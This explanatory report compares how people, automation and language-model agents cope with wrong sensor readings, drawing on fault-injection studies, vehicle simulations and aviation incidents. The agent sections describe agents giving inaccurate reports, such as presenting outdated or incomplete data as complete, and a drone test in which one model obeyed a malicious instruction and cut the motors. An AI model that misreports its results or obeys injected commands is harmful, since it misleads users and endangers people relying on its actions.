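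Every picture in the tests also contains one of 16 kinds of object, whereas a driver or a car in dust first has to notice that something is there, and may have no second chance. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road travels about 112 metres before stopping. If dust cuts visibility to 60 metres, correctly identifying an object at that distance is too late to avoid hitting it. The car would have to recognise the dust earlier and slow to about 73 km/h. NHTSA accordingly asked Tesla for the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. Tests on single photographs don't measure these times.

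People also see differently on the road than in the laboratory. A driver can lower the sun visor, move her head or slow down if the road looks wrong, while a fixed camera keeps the same view of the sun. But the students in the LAION-C experiment only had to look at pictures, whereas a driver who has been supervising software for an hour may have stopped watching the road.

The nine crashes don't settle the comparison either, because people also crash in glare and fog. Comparing failure rates would require knowing how many miles FSD drove in such conditions and how many crashes ordinary drivers had in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for a breakdown by weather or visibility.

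## Language-model agents given wrong readings

An agent built on a language model usually receives its readings as text, where a wrong number looks just like a right one. Several research groups have used fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting these agents' inputs, and recorded what the agents did next.

### How a wrong value reaches an agent

A language model continues the text it is given, called its context. In an agent, another program lets the model act. This program describes tools in the context, such as a function that looks up an account balance or one that moves a drone. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue.

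Suppose a user asks an agent to fill a car's 50-litre tank. The tank contains 20 litres, but the tool that reads the gauge returns 30. The agent adds 20 litres, and the tank ends up with 40. The agent gets no warning that the 30 is doubtful unless the tool flags it or a programmer has added a check against a range, a rate limit or a second gauge. The wrong value also stays in the context, where it can affect later steps. If the agent reads the gauge again and gets 40, it has evidence of an error, because 30 plus 20 should make 50.

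Agents also receive wrong data outside experiments. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected. The analysis suggests that weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the cause.

### An experiment with loud and silent faults

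In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated software, including a file system, a trading account and a car's controls. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families were each represented by two models. One was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, and the other answered directly.

Some of the 1,920 trials had no fault, and each of the others was set up with one of four faults. Three of these produced an error message: the tool could time out, disappear, or reject a request because one of its inputs had been renamed. The fourth was silent corruption, in which the tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content. A number might be off by 20 to 60%, or a list might be missing an item.

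The fault occurred once, usually early in the task, and later requests worked normally. In 226 trials it never occurred, mostly because the agent did not use the affected tool, and Kraishan excluded those trials. Another language model, which was not told which trials had faults, judged from the tool's result and the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Software ended in the same state as in a fault-free run | Extra steps |
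|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | about 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message. The three types of fault that produced these messages call for different responses, but agents detected them at almost identical rates, which suggests that agents were reacting mainly to the message itself. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and silent corruption, because both typically occurred at the second step.

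### What the 26.8% baseline means

To measure how often agents complained when nothing was wrong, Kraishan had the judge assess a tool result from the middle of each fault-free trial. Agents complained in 26.8% of the 306 trials in which that tool request had succeeded. This figure excludes trials in which the software returned a genuine error of its own, such as a failed login. Agents correctly acknowledged 90% of those errors.

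Some of the complaints about corrupted values would therefore have occurred anyway. Let d be the share of wrong values that agents really recognised, and suppose they complained about the rest as often as they did about good results. Then

0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268

which gives d = 0.44. The same calculation for the loud faults gives 0.88. On this assumption, agents recognised fewer than half of the silent faults but nearly nine in ten of the loud ones.

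A complaint from one of these agents is also weak evidence that a value is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 0.588/0.268, or about 2.2. If one result in 100 is silently wrong, a complaint raises the probability of a fault only from 1% to about 2%.

These rates depend on how the judge labelled the trials. Kraishan labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded. That agreement is high enough to support a 32-point gap between loud and silent faults, but it gives weaker support for smaller differences.

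### Reasoning models and an instruction to check

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models reported a problem with the result 9.3 percentage points less often than the models that answered directly, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. There was no clear difference in how often the two groups recovered.

The detection gap was clearest for Qwen, at 67.5% against 84.0%. For Claude it depended on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek it was small enough to be due to chance. The DeepSeek reasoning model also often wrote its tool requests as ordinary text, so those requests never ran.

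Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. But a reasoning model might also recognise a bad result and change course without reporting it. An agent that did this was counted as having missed the fault, so this behaviour would also produce fewer reported faults and more changes of plan.

In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan added an instruction telling the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for silent corruption was 59.6% with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Skitka's students likewise did no better when the screen told them to verify an aid's instructions. In an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, a short warning helped models spot silent errors, but those models were asked to judge a single output. Kraishan's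 agents had to notice the error while working through a longer task.

### Why silent corruption barely changed the end state

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the software ended in exactly the same state as when the same model did the same task without a fault. This measure is noisy because language models choose their words partly at random. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The 60.4% recovery rate after silent corruption is within this normal variation, and only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

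But the score measures only the state of the software. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the trial can still count as recovered because the account itself is unchanged. A wrong value could lower the score only if the agent used it in a later action, as in the fuel tank example.

Agents recovered about equally often whether they treated the result as a problem (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%), but these figures combine easy and hard faults. Within each type of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered somewhat more often, though part of that advantage came from differences between the models.

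### Incomplete and outdated data

Newer and larger models also do worse when bad data arrive without an error message. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 professional tasks, such as emergency triage and factory scheduling. With no faults, nine leading models completed 67.5% of the tasks on average. This fell to 62.6% with explicit errors and to 53.4% with silent faults (shortened lists, missing fields and outdated values).

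All nine models did worse with silent faults than with explicit ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 71.5% without faults to 68.1% with explicit errors and 53.9% with silent ones. Hu and colleagues also describe silent faults as harder than a mixture of the two kinds. That is less certain, because the averages differ by only one point and five of the nine models did worse on the mixture.

One task asked whether a 15-unit apartment building's income was at least 1.20 times its debt payments, as the lender required. The tool returned records for only two units, with no error message. Both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 requested the records again. Claude then received all 15 and correctly calculated a ratio of 1.19, just below the minimum. Kimi received the same two, assumed that the other 13 were like them and reported a ratio of 1.72.

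Kimi had apparently noticed the problem, since it also tried again. The fault lasted for a set number of tool calls and had ended by the time Claude made its second request. Claude was therefore partly lucky, but Kimi could still have reported that the data were incomplete.

A language model also simulated the software in these tasks, which allowed them to cover many professions but added another source of error. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the simulator, eight agents scored 29.3% on average, compared with 67.9% under the usual simulator. GPT-5.2 sometimes invented details or rules that were not part of the task. The usual simulator seems much more reliable, but the scores still depend on it.

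Retrying works when a fault is temporary, but an outdated database returns the same old value each time. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, gave five agents a task that asked for India's current population. They replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented the census figure as current, although the tool's result included its year. The other two gave a 2024 estimate, and one of them pointed out that the tool's figure was old.

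The census task was one of 120, ten for each of 12 types of fault. The five agents passed 92% of the tests involving timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed formats, but only 47.5% of those involving outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. To pass, an agent generally had to acknowledge the problem instead of inventing or accepting an answer. Mazumder and Lia wrote the tests in the second group themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. The gap is nevertheless in the same direction as in the other two studies.

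### Aircraft emergencies with correct instruments

Some similar vehicle tests don't measure how models handle wrong readings, because the instruments correctly report a fault that has occurred. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as the second pilot in a simulated Cessna or Piper. The models could read instruments and set switches while someone else flew. The 73 tasks included engine failures, fires and electrical faults, and the models had no emergency checklist.

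GPT-5.6 Sol did best, completing 72.6% of its runs without breaking a safety rule. It succeeded in all three attempts on 53.4% of the tasks. Across all models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the most important results but left something else undone. Models often skipped a step they had carried out in another run of the same task.

In one run, Qwen3.7-Max treated an electrical fire warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out, but the fire was still burning. The explanation was plausible, because some real warnings do stay on after the cause has gone. An agent trained or told to doubt its readings more might make this kind of mistake more often.

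### Diagnosing a shifted weight underwater

The instruments were also right in an experiment on a simulated autonomous underwater vehicle. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) studied a fault in which a weight slides forward inside the hull and pushes the nose down. The vehicle's elevator, a movable fin at the stern, can compensate for a small shift but not a large one. No sensor measures the weight's position, so a model has to infer the shift from pitch, depth and the elevator's angle.

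The researchers ran 480 trials with four models and three versions of the instructions. GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 75% of trials with the fullest engineering guidance, 70% with less and 43% with the least. It ranked the cause in its top three in 85 to 90% of trials under all three versions. The best of the smaller models, which could run on a local computer, did so in 60 to 78%.

Each model also had to decide whether to continue or abort the mission. The correct choice was to continue after a 5 mm shift and to abort after a 50 mm shift.

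| Model | 5 mm, level cruise | 5 mm, descent | 50 mm, level cruise | 50 mm, descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma aborted every time, which was right in half the trials. GPT-5.5 was right in about 79% of them, but it usually continued after the large shift during a descent, which is more dangerous than aborting unnecessarily. The elevator could compensate for a shift of up to 24 mm in cruise and 40 mm in the faster descent, so the 50 mm shift exceeded the limit by 26 mm in cruise but only 10 mm in the descent. The fault is also harder to see during a descent because the vehicle is supposed to point down and get deeper.

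Gemma often blamed the elevator for not following commands, although the measured angle showed that it was following them. The data were correct but the model misinterpreted them, so better sensors would not have prevented the error.

### A drone server that reported false completions

In a third study of vehicles, a false report reached the models by accident. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that passes a model's commands to a drone and returns flight information. Eleven models flew a set of simulated missions with two autopilot programs. The researchers judged success from the flight data, not the models' claims.

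Some of the server's messages described a whole mission when the server had tracked only one leg of it. In one type of mission, it reported a completion that had not happened. The models acted on these messages, much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on a lamp that indicated less than they thought. The models' only error in such cases was that they did not compare the message with the drone's position.

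Ramos Silva and Burke corrected the server and flew the affected missions again. Some of the failures disappeared. In other missions the drone still took off, climbed and never left its launch point, so the false messages explain only part of the problem.

The models also had no clock. When a mission required them to hover for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 simulated flights came within two seconds of that. In nine cases, a model announced a ten-second wait but gave the next command in the same message, which left no time to wait.

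One mission exposed the models to a malicious instruction. Only Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off obeyed, cutting the drone's motors in all ten simulated trials. With reasoning switched on, it refused every time. Reasoning may therefore help a model reject a dangerous command, although one model is too few to establish this. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning did not help with flagging wrong numbers.

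### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can catch some of these faults before the model sees them. When Mazumder and Lia had a program automatically retry failed requests for Llama 3.3, the weakest of their agents, the agent went from passing three of ten timeout tests to all ten. The program did not help with outdated data, where the score went from four to three, because no error triggered a retry. For outdated data, they suggest comparing a value's date with the date the task requires. A program can do this reliably if the tool supplies a date.

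Halba and colleagues similarly propose that the vehicle's own software calculate whether the elevator is following its commands and how much control remains. A model would then receive a plain statement that the elevator works, instead of working it out from a table of angles. Kraishan recommends checking values as they enter the context, since a monitor that counts only error messages will miss the same faults agents miss. A range check would catch a fuel level greater than the tank's capacity, but not the 30 litres in the earlier example.

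The drone server also had a geofence, a boundary that it enforced regardless of what the model requested. In 110 simulated trials, the mission instructions called for a flight beyond this boundary. The models declined in 48 trials and the server blocked the flight in the other 62, so no drone left the permitted area. However, if the drone's position reading were wrong, the server could allow a flight that it should block.

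### The models tested and the missing human score

Kraishan tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and DeepSeek-R1, which dates from early 2025. Three of the five agents in *AgentCheck* also used small models, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1 mini. The tests of professional tasks and aircraft emergencies used stronger models. But by October 2026 newer models had overtaken every model named in this section, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

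It is less clear that the gap between loud and silent faults has closed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models that did well without faults did not always cope better with them. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on clean data and lost 9.2 points to silent faults, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had the third-highest clean score, lost 17.6. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest clean score of the nine models and lost only 6.8. In *AgentCheck*, however, the newest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 29 of 40 tests with bad data, and the much older Llama 3.3 passed 13.

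None of these studies reports how people score on the same tasks. In two of them, people labelled a sample of the agents' responses but did not do the tasks themselves. Without a human score, the 58.8% in Kraishan's experiment is hard to judge, because some of the corrupted values may have been impossible to detect. If a tool reports a balance of $1,300 instead of $1,000 and nothing else in the task mentions the balance, a careful accountant would accept it too.

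## Comparing people and machines on the same fault

Even when people and machines both have scores, researchers have often tested them separately, with different faults and rules, so comparing the scores can be misleading.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the person and the machine must face the same fault with the same information and time, and both must have the authority to act on what they find. The comparison must count false alarms as well as misses, because a pilot or program can avoid every miss by distrusting every reading.

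It is hard to give people and machines the same information when comparing how they handle a fault. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. An electrical short can make a full container look empty. An operator who remembers filling it recently has good reason to doubt the alert. If the operator then does better than an alarm program, it may be only because the program had no access to the filling records.

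A researcher therefore has to choose between testing ability and testing equipment as installed. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the autothrottle used only one of the aircraft's two altimeters. A test of ability would give it both, while a test of the installed system would leave it with one.

The comparison also depends on how much authority and time each side has. An autopilot that disconnects as soon as its speed readings disagree cannot attempt a recovery. Computers have the advantage when a spike lasts a few tenths of a second, while people have time to think when a fault lasts for hours. The result can also depend on which people are tested. In Zheng and colleagues' study, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to level an aircraft with blocked speed probes, so a machine could do better than the airline pilots but worse than the test pilots.

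People also raise false alarms by rejecting instruments that work. In *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe a corporate jet whose captain had an odd airspeed reading on one flight in April 1991. On the next flight, the first officer's reading rose and an overspeed warning sounded. The crew reduced power, and the captain's display showed the speed falling. Because of the earlier flight, they assumed the captain's display was wrong again. In fact, it was right and the first officer's air data computer had failed. The aircraft stalled before the crew recovered.

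### The cost of misses and false alarms

One formula combines both kinds of error:

expected cost per hour = p·(miss rate)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − p)·(false-alarm rate)·(cost of a false alarm)

Here p is the chance of a fault in that hour. The miss rate is the share of faults that go unnoticed, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of a false alarm in an hour without a fault.

Boeing's engineers estimate that unreliable airspeed occurs about once in 10 million flight hours. Over that many hours, a monitor that catches 99% of these faults and raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours would produce about one real alarm and 100 false ones. Most crews who see the alarm would see a false one, and they may start to ignore it.

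Suppose that crews without the monitor catch only 90% of the faults but raise just one false alarm per million hours. The table gives the expected loss for each per million hours, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Cost of a miss | Monitor | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 10.1 | 2 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 11 | 11 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 20 | 101 |

The monitor does five times as much harm as the crew in the first row and about a fifth as much in the last, although neither is any better at noticing faults in one row than in the other. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. A message on a screen does little harm, but disconnecting the autopilot in cloud can cause an emergency. The same monitor could therefore be worth having if it only displays messages, but too dangerous if it can disconnect the autopilot.

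The two rates are also hard to measure because the events are rare. Researchers can inject faults into a simulator as often as they like, but a crew that flew eight hours every day would need 34 years to complete 100,000 hours. A program can replay recorded flights much faster, so its false-alarm rate is often easier to estimate than a pilot's.

### Why accident records mislead

Accident files record the failures of whoever had control last. Suppose automation handles 900 of 1,000 faults and passes the hardest 100 to pilots, who recover from 95. The files will contain five crashes, all with a pilot at the controls. They will omit the 95 flights the pilots saved and the 900 faults the automation handled, so someone who reads only those files may conclude that pilots are the weak point.

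Kramer, Etherington and colleagues at NASA note that accident statistics list the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. There is little or no data on how many accidents crews prevent. The crew's save on the flight before Lion Air 610 might also have gone unrecorded if the same aircraft had not crashed the next morning.

Some cases in which people catch a fault in time are recorded. On 21 November 2013, the captain of an Etihad A330 in Brisbane abandoned a take-off because his airspeed display had failed. Engineers looked for the fault but did not find its cause, and they released the aircraft. On the second attempt the crew noticed the airspeed discrepancy too late to stop, so they took off, turned back and landed overweight. A wasp nest had almost completely blocked the captain's airspeed probe during about two hours on the ground.

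A NASA team has tried to estimate the number of saves. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by the team in the magazine of a North American pilots' union, starts from observations that pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. The team concludes that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The arithmetic works if human error contributed to 80% of accidents:

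0.20 × 629,000 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

But this is a count of interventions, and many malfunctions would not have caused a crash even if the crew had left them alone. If one in 1,000 would have, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one that human error contributed to. The ratio depends on that fraction, which nobody knows. The union also campaigns against reducing airline crews below two pilots, so it has an interest in a high figure.

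### Airspeed faults before Air France 447

Records of incidents that ended safely are a partial remedy. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, choosing those with crew reports and recorded data. The aircraft belonged to five airlines and were flying in cloud and turbulence between 34,000 and 39,000 feet.

| What happened | Cases out of 13 |
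|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| The autothrust disconnected | 10 |
| The stall warning sounded | 9 |
| The crew descended deliberately | 5 |
| The crew did not identify the fault as unreliable airspeed | 4 |
| The records showed the crew using the unreliable-airspeed procedure | 0 |
| The aircraft left its safe range of speed and attitude | 0 |

The longest continuous loss of valid speed was three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with roughly one minute on Air France 447. Two of the four crews that misread the fault thought the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The other two considered the speeds "erroneous rather than unreliable", which matters because the procedure they needed had "unreliable" in its title.

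The crews therefore stayed safe without following the prescribed procedure, and sometimes without diagnosing the fault correctly. Most kept the aircraft at its cruise attitude or descended to gain a margin above the stall. The aircraft's stability helped. When BEA simulated the first 54 seconds of the Air France emergency without the copilot's stick movements, the aircraft slowly rolled but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. A safe outcome in such a case is partly due to the crew making few control inputs.

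These cases show little about how well the automation could have recovered, because it handed over control every time. Some automation stayed on or came back on, but it did not always work correctly. In two cases the autothrust stayed on and engine fan speed varied between 48% and 100%. In seven cases an autopilot came back on during the event, twice while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. BEA warned that an autopilot using such readings could make control movements unsuited to the aircraft's real speed.

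Even 13 safe outcomes out of 13 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 21%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that at least 99 crews in 100 would cope, BEA would have needed about 300 cases without a failure.

The selection may also have left out harder cases. BEA excluded a TAM flight of November 2003 because it had no crew report. On that flight, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded several times, and they responded with strong nose-down movements. For four minutes the people on board felt forces ranging from nearly twice their normal weight to a slight upward pull, although the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

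Other cases never reached the airlines' files. One operator searched the recorded data from its A330s and found 14 possible events, but crews had noticed and reported only four of them. Without the recordings, the operator would have underestimated both how many faults occurred and how many ended safely.

### NASA's experiment with smaller crews

NASA and the FAA tried to measure what pilots contribute by comparing flights with and without a second pilot at work. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 36 pilots, in 18 crews, flew a simulated Boeing 737-800 from Denver to Albuquerque. The normal flight took 85 minutes, with an air traffic controller and other traffic on the radio. Some flights had two pilots at work throughout, some had one pilot resting, and some had only one pilot. The six fault scenarios included unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak and a rudder trim problem.

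In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017) examined how crews responded to the airspeed fault. They used different pilots for each crew size so that no pilot faced the same surprise twice, but this meant that differences in skill between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of crew size.

The experiment can estimate how much a second pilot adds to the chance of a safe outcome by comparing flights with two pilots to flights with one. It can't estimate how much the two pilots add together, because no group flew without a pilot. A small difference between two pilots and one could mean that the automation was excellent or that one pilot was enough to make up for its faults.

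The small number of crews also limits the conclusions. Even if all 18 had recovered from the same fault, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15%. Dividing them into three groups increases the uncertainty.

A later NASA experiment changed the information instead of the crew. In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested 12 airline crews with a left speed probe that became blocked as they climbed through 15,500 feet. A blocked probe traps pressure while the outside pressure falls, so the displayed speed rises. At 280 knots, the first 1,000 feet of further climb add more than 20 knots to the reading. The crews saw a disagreement light after about ten seconds and then heard a false overspeed warning that did not stop.

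Half the crews faced the speed fault with standard displays. The others had a shorter checklist and a diagram that traced the bad speed from the probe to the systems using it. Each crew also faced a hydraulic leak with the other set of displays. Pilots responded significantly better with the new displays, but every crew used the standard displays on its second flight and the new ones on its third, so practice in the simulator may explain part of the gain. If the displays account for most of it, a machine that outperforms crews with old displays might do worse than the same crews with better ones.

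### Accidents that crews made less severe

In the FAA-sponsored study *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) looked for human contributions in 14 real accidents that ended better than might have been expected. They found most of these cases in an FAA database and among winners of the pilots' union's airmanship awards. They separated actions that adapted an existing procedure from solutions the crew had to invent, and listed the strokes of luck that helped.

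Two of the 14 involved faulty or missing flight data: Qantas 72 and an ExpressJet flight that lost all its air data computers in 2015. On Qantas 72, the captain saw his speed and altitude readings fluctuate and used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. He flew by hand after the first autopilot disconnected, apart from one very brief attempt to use it again. Sarter and colleagues credit the hand flying with a faster response to the next pitch-down. That assumes the second autopilot would have done worse, which a simulator replay could test.

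The study deliberately leaves out the crews' mistakes. In 2001, an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. Its crew received a correct warning that the fuel was unbalanced and pumped fuel from the good side to the leaking side, where it was lost. Both engines stopped, and the crew glided for 19 minutes to a safe landing in the Azores. The study lists the landing among the crew's contributions but leaves out the pumping.

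The study can therefore show what good crews are able to do, but not how often they do it. Every crew in it succeeded to some extent, so its bias is the opposite of an accident file's. It also includes no automated system that faced the same emergencies alone.

Sarter and colleagues conclude that pilots will probably still be needed to handle hidden software faults, unforeseen failures and floods of alarms. They argue this partly on the grounds that machines lack common sense and causal reasoning, a claim they base on a 2021 article. GPT-5.5's diagnoses of the underwater vehicle's fault suggest that this claim is outdated.

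### Two airliners with blocked probes

Etherington and colleagues' paper on displays also describes a simulator session that was closer to a test of machines. Someone blocked the speed probes of two recently certified but unnamed airliner types one after another. Both simulators ran the real aircraft's software, and both types used voting to determine their speed.

Neither aircraft alerted the pilots after the first blockage, and only one displayed an advisory message after the second. After the third, one aircraft replaced the speed on the left display with a value calculated from other data and warned both pilots. The other showed a message that the standby speed display had failed, although it was the only correct one left, and its automation kept following the wrong speed.

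This becomes dangerous in a descent. The outside pressure rises while the pressure in the blocked probe stays the same, so the measured speed falls. The automation responded to the false loss of speed by applying full power, which pushed the real speed past the aircraft's design limit.

The same fault produced opposite results in two designs, so a single score for "automation" would have meant very little. The better design used data that did not depend on the blocked probes. However, the paper does not report the number of runs or a score for pilots in those two aircraft, so even this session did not compare people with machines.

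### Process plants and other machines

A simulated chemical plant would be a convenient place to compare people and machines on the same fault, because researchers already share one. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a fault detector for the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant that exists only as software. The detector's designers aimed to reduce missed faults, false alarms and computing time. They compared algorithms, but the same measures would suit human operators equally well.

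Published claims differ on how well operators can catch sensor faults. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) argues that an experienced operator can spot a wrong reading by looking at related ones and so avoid a needless shutdown, which the control system usually cannot do. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) says that modern plants have too many sensors for people to check comfortably by hand. Both papers use these claims to justify building an algorithm, and neither claim comes from a test comparing an algorithm with people.

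An operator might judge one suspicious gauge better than a program does but still be too slow to check the whole plant routinely. Spending ten seconds on each of 1,000 sensors would take nearly three hours, and by then the first readings would be out of date.

The same papers describe an error that a simple count of hits and misses would hide. A program that uses a faulty temperature sensor to check a velocity reading may flag the velocity sensor instead. With many connected sensors, one fault can make several healthy ones appear faulty. The crew of the corporate jet made the same kind of error in 1991, when they noticed a real problem but blamed the wrong instrument. A fair test would record these cases separately, since an operator who switches off the healthy sensor may be worse off than one who noticed nothing.

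The evidence on drones, the underwater vehicle and Tesla's cameras also includes no human score for comparison. Image tests such as LAION-C do include one, but their participants weren't steering a vehicle.

### How large a fair test would have to be

If a machine recovered from an airspeed fault 99% of the time and crews recovered 95% of the time, crews would fail five times as often. Researchers would need about 280 trials on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. But NASA's two experiments had only 18 and 12 crews.

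More flights with the same crews would not solve the problem, because a crew is no longer unprepared after its first blocked probe. Researchers can test a program on the fault thousands of times by clearing its memory, but if nothing else changes, it may repeat the same result. They would have to vary the weather, the altitude and the order in which the probes fail, and give each crew one of those versions without warning.
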